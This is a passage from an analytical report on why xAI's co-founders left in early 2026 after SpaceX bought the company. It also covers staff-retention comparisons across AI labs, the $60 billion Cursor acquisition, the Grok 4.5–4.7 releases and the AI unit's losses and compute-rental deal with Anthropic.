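departures as a share of starting staff = growth ÷ (ratio − 1)

Zeki estimates that Anthropic's research and engineering staff grew by about 152 per cent a year, and OpenAI's by 97 per cent. This gives

Anthropic: 152% ÷ 21 ≈ 7%

OpenAI: 97% ÷ 4.7 ≈ 21%

Anthropic still does much better, but the gap is about threefold rather than the fourfold gap between the ratios. The results are approximate because the calculation combines ratios for 2025 with growth averaged over several years.

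The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) measured retention more directly, using its database of more than 650 million professionals to check how many people were still at a company two years after joining. The figures cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. The last column below converts each rate into an average annual loss, assuming people left at a steady pace.

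| Company | Still there after two years | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% |

Fortune (2025) described the same rates as covering people hired "over the last two years". That would be a different and less useful measure, because it would include new hires who had hardly had time to leave.

SignalFire could not have included xAI in this group, because Musk did not incorporate it until March 2023. But its rates provide a rough standard for xAI's founders. Two years after the July 2023 launch, ten of the twelve were still there, or 83 per cent. By the end of January 2026, about two and a half years after the launch, a group of twelve would have lost

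12 × (1 − 0.80^1.25) ≈ 2.9 people at Anthropic's rate

12 × (1 − 0.67^1.25) ≈ 4.7 people at OpenAI's rate

xAI had lost four. Its founders were therefore leaving about as fast as ordinary staff at other leading AI companies. That is not especially good, since founders usually own more of a company than later employees and feel more responsible for it.

SignalFire's hiring ratios are far lower than Zeki's. According to OODA Loop, Anthropic hired 2.68 engineers for each one it lost, OpenAI 2.18, Meta 2.07 and Google 1.17. The two firms covered different jobs and periods, but that may not fully explain an eightfold difference for Anthropic. Both rely on public information such as online career profiles, which people often update late. The order of the companies is more reliable than the exact numbers.

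Average length of service is a worse guide, because rapid hiring also lowers it. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimated in November 2026 that half of Anthropic's employees had been there for less than about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus*. A company growing by 152 per cent a year doubles in size every nine months, so half its staff would be that new even if nobody ever left.

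Some well-known teams have also shrunk at companies that were not in obvious trouble. Zeki found that 13 of the 29 people named on the paper about AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, had left by August 2026. That is 45 per cent in the five years after publication. xAI's founding team shrank somewhat faster, losing a third of its members in under three years.

xAI did surprisingly well in the only recent staff comparison that includes it. In August 2026 the recruitment firm Christian & Timbers ranked xAI's employees third among US technology companies for how hard they were for competitors to hire away, behind those of Anthropic and OpenAI and ahead of those of Palantir and Google DeepMind. The Thai news site RYT9 (2026) reports that the firm interviewed senior executives over six months, as part of research into engineers who work directly with customers.

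That ranking does not measure attrition. It does not count people who leave because of illness, to start a company or because they are fired, which are the kinds of exit that featured most in news coverage of xAI. It also came out months after the last of Musk's co-founders had left, so it describes the people who remained.

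## Why did the remaining founders leave, and how did xAI fare without them?

Musk's seven remaining co-founders left xAI in February and March 2026, within eight weeks of SpaceX buying the company. The best-supported explanation is pressure over Grok's performance, though it probably does not account for all seven. Owning SpaceX shares may also have made it easier to leave. xAI released three new versions of Grok between July and September, with a lot of help from the coding company Cursor. Musk said Grok was still behind the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

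### The SpaceX deal

SpaceX announced the purchase on Monday 2 February, ahead of a flotation that Musk was planning for later in the year, as O'Brien reported in *Musk merges SpaceX, xAI ahead of potential IPO* (2026). SpaceX paid in its own shares, not cash. According to The Next Web, the deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, so xAI's shareholders received

$250 billion ÷ $1.25 trillion = 20%

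of the combined company. The price was about 9 per cent above xAI's reported valuation in January. Musk ran both companies, so it does not show what an independent buyer would have paid.

The deal gave xAI a richer owner, and *xAI Blasts Off* predicted that it would lead to better financing for AI research. But SpaceX could not easily cover xAI's costs from its own profits. Its satellite internet business made an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025, about 70 per cent of what the AI business lost that year, according to figures in SpaceX's amended flotation prospectus, the *S-1/A*.

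Musk said the purpose of the acquisition was to build data centres in orbit, which he expected to become the cheapest source of computing power for AI. SpaceX acknowledged in the prospectus that nobody had yet run AI computing in space. On 6 May, Musk announced that xAI would stop being a separate company and become part of SpaceX under the name SpaceXAI, according to Tesla North's *Elon Musk Merges xAI Into SpaceX to Create New ‘SpaceXAI’ Brand* (2026).

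### Seven exits in 45 days

The Information reported that Tony Wu announced his departure early on Tuesday 10 February and Jimmy Ba announced his late the same day. They were the fifth and sixth of Musk's eleven co-founders to leave.

| Founder | Date | Work at xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Tony Wu | 10 February | Led the reasoning team |
| Jimmy Ba | 10 February | Led research and safety |
| Toby Pohlen | By 16 March | Led Macrohard |
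| Zihang Dai | By 16 March | Founding researcher |
| Guodong Zhang | 12 March | Oversaw image generation |
| Manuel Kroiss | Late March | Led pretraining |
| Ross Nordeen | 27 March | Musk's "right-hand operator" |

The dates for Pohlen and Dai are the least certain. On 16 March, Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that nine of the eleven had left, including two in February and two in the previous week. Those four and the four who had left by the end of January make only eight. Pohlen is probably the ninth, since the article mentions his exit separately. About a dozen senior engineers had also left.

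Ordinary turnover does not explain this. SignalFire's figures for Meta, the company with the highest losses in its comparison, imply that about 20 per cent of staff left each year. At that rate, the expected number of exits among seven people in 45 days is

7 × (1 − 0.80^(45/365)) ≈ 0.19

All seven remaining founders left. The first four had left over nearly three years, apparently for unrelated reasons. The later departures are much more likely to have shared causes or to have influenced one another.

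### Musk's explanation

Musk spoke about the departures at a company-wide meeting on 11 February, the day after Wu and Ba announced theirs. He compared a growing company to an organism that starts as a single cell and develops organs and limbs. He said some people were "better suited for the early stages of a company" and thanked those who had left. His remarks appear in *Elon Musk Reveals xAI's Insane Supercluster & SpaceX Moon Mission Secrets* (2026), an AI-processed transcript of an edited recording.

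He then presented a new structure with four product divisions:

- Grok's main model and its voice product, which xAI was merging into one team
- A separate model for coding
- Imagine, for images and video
- Macrohard, for automating office work

Infrastructure teams supported all four by running the data centres' training software and keeping the products online. Many of the staff responsible for the products worked in London.

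Musk's account is partly true. xAI had grown from twelve people to several hundred engineers and researchers, and someone who enjoys building the first version of a product may dislike managing a large department. The reorganisation may also have pushed people out directly, and The Deep Dive reported that it included layoffs. Musk had probably been planning the changes before Wu and Ba left, since one day was hardly enough time to plan four divisions and arrange a presentation by each. Either man might have learned that his role would shrink.

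But the explanation doesn't fit the later exits well, because Musk had just given several of those people important jobs in the new structure. Pohlen presented Macrohard at the meeting. The transcript garbles some names, but the two people who presented coding seem to have been Kroiss and Zhang. One described the other as "our best engineer in the company" and said that was why he would lead the work. Someone who spoke about long videos was probably Haotian Liu, who left in the same week as Zhang.

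All of them had left by 27 March. Musk is unlikely to have put people in charge of the company's next stage if he thought they were unsuited to it. He may have been thinking only of Wu and Ba when he talked about the early stages, or he may have changed his mind about the others.

### Pressure over Grok

The week before Wu and Ba left, Wayt reported that Musk was unhappy with Grok's progress. He also wrote in The Information that the two might not be the last senior people to leave in the coming weeks, which proved correct. The Next Web reported that Ba resigned amid tension over demands to improve the models. That is the most specific reason reported for any of the seven exits, but it is second-hand, and Ba does not appear to have confirmed it.

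Musk's stated view of the company changed quickly. At the February meeting, he said xAI was moving faster than any other company and that "no one's even close". He expected Grok's coding model to be state of the art in two to three months. About four weeks later, he wrote on X that xAI was "not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it "from the foundations up". Bloomberg Law dates the post to 12 March, while The Next Web gives 13 March.

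Coding was the main problem. Musk acknowledged that xAI's tools could not compete with Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, according to The Next Web. Zhang, who seems to have been working on coding as well as images, announced he was leaving on the same day as Musk's post. The two events are probably connected, but it is unclear how. Musk may have pushed Zhang out because the coding work was going badly, or Zhang may have left because he did not want to spend another year rebuilding it.

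The Next Web argued that Musk's admission supported the founders' decision to leave, since they had little incentive to stay for the rebuild. The admission could equally support a decision by Musk to remove them, because they had built the system he was criticising, although he had approved their work and controlled the budget.

Musk's management style may have contributed too. Wayt described him as an extremely demanding boss who, when focused on a problem, either fires people or "makes their lives so miserable they quit". Senior people were also leaving Tesla that week, and The Next Web described the same pattern at Twitter, which lost about 80 per cent of its workforce after Musk bought it in 2022. But his style alone does not explain the timing, since he was presumably just as demanding in 2024, when only one founder left. The difference in early 2026 was that he had become dissatisfied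 with xAI's main product just before a very large flotation.

### Money and offers from rivals

The SpaceX deal gave the founders a reason to feel financially secure, if they did not already. xAI has not published how many shares each of them owned, but even a 0.1 per cent stake would have become SpaceX shares worth $250 million at the deal price. Those shares would have been worth roughly $400 million by the end of SpaceX's first day on the stock market in June.

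A founder who left would not normally lose all their shares. Start-ups usually hand over founders' shares gradually, often over four years. If xAI did so over four years from its launch in July 2023, a founder who left in mid-March 2026 would have earned 32 of 48 months' worth, or two-thirds. They could keep those shares and benefit from the flotation without working for SpaceX.

By the same calculation, the founders also had a reason to stay, because the remaining third would have been worth a great deal. SpaceX was still private in March, so they could not yet sell on the stock market. Their money made it possible to leave, but it is a weaker explanation of why they wanted to.

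Rivals could also offer a lot. The Next Web reported that Meta had offered packages of up to $300 million over four years to keep top researchers. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were all expanding their research teams. But high pay had been available elsewhere throughout 2025, when xAI lost just two founders, and The Next Web left open the question of where the eleven were going. To tell whether rivals attracted the founders or hired people who had already decided to leave, we would need to know who received an offer and when.

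The Next Web concluded that xAI's problems were organisational, since the founders had left despite the company's $250 billion valuation and access to SpaceX's resources. The publication underestimated the effect of the valuation, because a founder whose shares have become very valuable has less financial need to stay in a job he dislikes.

### Safety and the Devin Kim lawsuit

Some of the most detailed public allegations about safety inside xAI come from Devin Kim, an engineer who says the company fired him in September 2025 for raising concerns about Grok. Kim, who had previously worked on AI safety at the training-data supplier Scale AI, sued xAI and SpaceX in a California state court on 9 June 2026. According to eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026), he alleges that he repeatedly warned that Grok could spread discriminatory content or information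 about weapons.

Kim also alleges that xAI put speed ahead of safety after the "MechaHitler" posts of July 2025, Barrientos reports in *AI Safety Engineer Claims xAI Fired Him for Raising Grok Concerns*.

These are one side's claims about events about five months before the founders started leaving in large numbers. They also offer little support for the idea that Ba left over safety, because Barrientos reports that Kim accuses Ba himself of ignoring safety directives before the dismissal. If that accusation is false, the lawsuit is weaker evidence about xAI's approach to safety in general.

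None of the seven appears to have publicly said he left over a safety dispute. The scandal over Grok's sexualised images was still recent in February, and some may have been uncomfortable with it. But a founder who wanted to work on safety could have said so without criticising Musk, as Igor Babuschkin did in 2025.

### From hiring two people to buying the company

Musk started recruiting almost as soon as he announced the rebuild. xAI hired Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg from Anysphere, which makes the AI coding assistant Cursor. Musk also said that he and a colleague were going back through old job applications, and he apologised to the many talented people xAI had turned down, some without an interview.

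This was a sensible way to find people quickly, though it reflects on xAI's earlier hiring. At the February meeting, one presenter had asked staff to search their phone books and LinkedIn contacts for candidates who were clever, driven and nice. Another said xAI was "not an easy place to work" and called it "a grind", which may have been honest but would put some people off.

In April, SpaceX obtained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion. The alternative was to pay $10 billion to "work together", according to WTOP's *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026). Investors had valued Cursor at $29.3 billion five months earlier. SpaceX confirmed on 16 June that it would buy the company, and the deal took effect on 14 August, according to Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026).

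The price was almost a quarter of what SpaceX had paid for all of xAI, including Grok, X and the Memphis data centres. Musk was willing to spend heavily to solve the problem he had described in March.

Cursor brought customers as well as engineers. xAI had few business users, and SpaceX was interested in Cursor's access to expert programmers. A coding assistant can also be a good source of training data, because its developer can see which suggestions programmers accept, correct or delete, and use that to train a model to write more useful code.

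Cursor, in turn, needed computing power. The two companies had been training models together since April, and Cursor said the acquisition would give it access to "the largest fleet of GPUs in the world", as quoted in The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*. (GPUs are the processors developers use to train AI.) It hoped to build models that were stronger and cheaper to run.

### The flotation and the missing founders

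SpaceX listed its shares on 12 June and raised $75 billion. The shares closed at $160.95 on the first day, valuing the company at about $2.1 trillion, according to ProPakistani's *Elon Musk’s xAI Officially Rebrands as SpaceXAI*. The loss of Musk's co-founders did not deter investors, but they were also buying a rocket company and Starlink, so the share price is a poor measure of their confidence in Grok.

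In the prospectus, SpaceX warned investors that it might struggle to recruit and keep skilled staff. A shortage of workers had already made hiring harder, particularly in AI. SpaceX wrote that "continued turnover may impact employee morale" and could cause other difficulties as the AI business grew. It also acknowledged that it had lost new employees to competitors before it benefited from training them.

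On 16 June, SOC Investment Group, a shareholder group that advises union-affiliated pension funds, wrote to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It complained that SpaceX had not disclosed the departure of most of xAI's co-founders between February and late March, or Musk's statement about rebuilding xAI. Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) notes that the group owned no SpaceX shares and had criticised the company before.

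The complaint about disclosure is reasonable. "Continued turnover" could describe a few junior engineers changing jobs, and an investor would learn much more if told that all eleven of Musk's co-founders had left. However, the departures were already public, so anyone following the company could have known about them.

SOC also asked whether SpaceX should have tested xAI's assets for impairment, arguing that the departures and Musk's criticism were grounds for doing so. A company may have to reduce an asset's recorded value and report a loss if the asset can no longer bring in that much.

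This part of the complaint may matter less than the $250 billion price suggests. SpaceX bought the AI business in 2026, but its prospectus gives results for that business from 2023 onwards. This suggests SpaceX combined the companies' accounts using their existing values, as US rules require when the same person controls both. If so, xAI never appeared in SpaceX's accounts at $250 billion, and SpaceX has nothing near that amount to write off. The SEC declined to comment on the case.

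### Three new versions of Grok

Grok 4.5, the first new Grok model after the flotation, came out on 8 July. SpaceX and Cursor trained it together for coding and office tasks more than for casual conversation. Musk called it "Opus-class", after Anthropic's Opus models, but said it was faster, cheaper and used fewer tokens for the same work (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). It was priced far below Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, according to Wheatley's *SpaceXAI's newest AI model Grok 4.5 dramatically undercuts Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

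In *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor*, Peers seemed pleasantly surprised that the AI unit was releasing something useful to businesses. Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August. In *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6*, Hall (2026) thought the company was repairing Grok's reputation. Deutscher reported the release of Grok 4.7 on 21 September, with improvements to safety and the handling of long tasks.

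| Version | Released | Musk's or the company's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | In the same class as Anthropic's Opus |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | Level with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 September 2026 | Roughly level with Anthropic's Opus 5.0 |

xAI made three releases in 75 days, a fast pace, after losing every co-founder except Musk. This is good evidence that the company could still train and release models, but weaker evidence of their quality. Independent testers give every model the same tests, whereas all three comparisons came from the developer, which can choose the tests on which its model does best.

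The comparisons are also hard to reconcile. In August the company rated Grok 4.6 equal to Claude Fable 5. In September Musk compared Grok 4.7 with Opus 5.0 and suggested Grok 4.9 might reach the level of Fable and OpenAI's Astra, according to IT之家. Anthropic may have improved Fable in the meantime, or the company may have overstated Grok 4.6's performance in August.

Musk's less flattering remarks are more convincing because he had a strong incentive to present Grok as the leader. If Grok needed two more versions before it might match Astra and Fable, Grok 4.7 did not match them. The Information headlined its report on Musk's first address to Cursor's staff "Grok Is Falling Behind". By these accounts, xAI was close enough to compete on price but was not in the lead. Musk did not include Google in his comparison, so it does not show how Grok compared with Gemini.

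Grok 4.8 was still in reinforcement learning in November. Even if it came out soon afterwards, under Musk's September timetable xAI would need at least one more release to match those models, assuming Anthropic and OpenAI made no further progress.

### Renting computers to a competitor

xAI's financial results got worse in early 2026. The AI business had an operating loss of $2.5 billion in the first quarter, compared with $0.9 billion a year earlier. Its revenue was $818 million, about a third less than Twitter alone had once made in a quarter, as Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) points out. It was therefore losing about $3 for every dollar it took in, compared with $2 in 2025.

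Buying and running many more processors explains the 2.6-fold growth in xAI's losses much better than the founders' exits do. The maximum power that its computing equipment could draw had risen from about 0.3 to 1 gigawatt in a year. The exits cannot explain much of the growth in losses because five of the seven founders left in March or very late in February, when the quarter was nearly over.

Then the business acquired a very large customer. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent computing power at Colossus and Colossus 2 until May 2029. The price was $1.25 billion a month after a cheaper start in May and June, according to a passage from the prospectus quoted in cachecow's *SpaceX S-1*, a forum thread. A full quarter of rent comes to

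3 × $1.25 billion = $3.75 billion

which is about 4.6 times the AI unit's entire revenue in the first quarter. From July onwards, rising revenue could therefore tell investors almost nothing about whether people wanted to use Grok. The unit could make more money from a competitor's success than from its own models.

The agreement also casts doubt on a common excuse for slow progress in AI, a shortage of computing power and energy. At the February meeting, a presenter on coding had said that these were probably his main limitation. Three months later, SpaceX was renting out a large amount of both. It may have needed the cash more than faster training, but it would have been less willing to rent processors to a rival if its researchers could have made full use of them all.

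### How much did the departures matter?

The exits did not cause xAI's weakness in coding, which came before them. xAI's engineers had relied on Anthropic's Claude in January, and Musk's complaints about the coding tools concerned work done while most of the founders were still there. The disappointing product probably led to the loss of the people responsible for it.

The departures are more likely to have hurt pretraining. A member of the infrastructure team told the February meeting that only about 15 people had worked on pretraining at the time of Grok 3, perhaps seven of them on the training software. These engineers had to keep 100,000 processors in sync. Each training step took about five seconds, during which a network switch could fail, a connection could drop or a processor could burn out.

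The team had expected its software to cope, but at about 30,000 processors it did not work properly, and the team had to rewrite almost half of it. People who have been through that know which faults to expect and which repairs have already failed. The company kept so little documentation that it may never have written much of this down. One departure from a group of seven removes a seventh of the staff, and losing a leader such as Kroiss could do more harm than that.

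The long wait for Grok 5, which Musk blamed partly on an engineering rewrite, fits this explanation. The new team may have needed to replace software that only its original developers, who had left, fully understood. In that case, losing the founders contributed to the delay. But the old software may have been as badly designed as Musk said, and even the original team would have had to rewrite it. The delay would then be partly the result of earlier decisions by the founders and Musk.

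Money clearly helped xAI recover. Few AI companies could lose their whole founding team and then buy a leading coding company for $60 billion. Grok 4.5 and its successors were partly Cursor's work, so they show that SpaceX could pay to replace the founders, at least in coding, but not that the founders had been unnecessary.

Musk also changed strategy, moving people and computing power towards coding and office agents. As a result, most of the Grok Imagine team had lost their jobs by November. The video business had continued after Patel and Zhang left, but it did not survive the decision to spend the money elsewhere.
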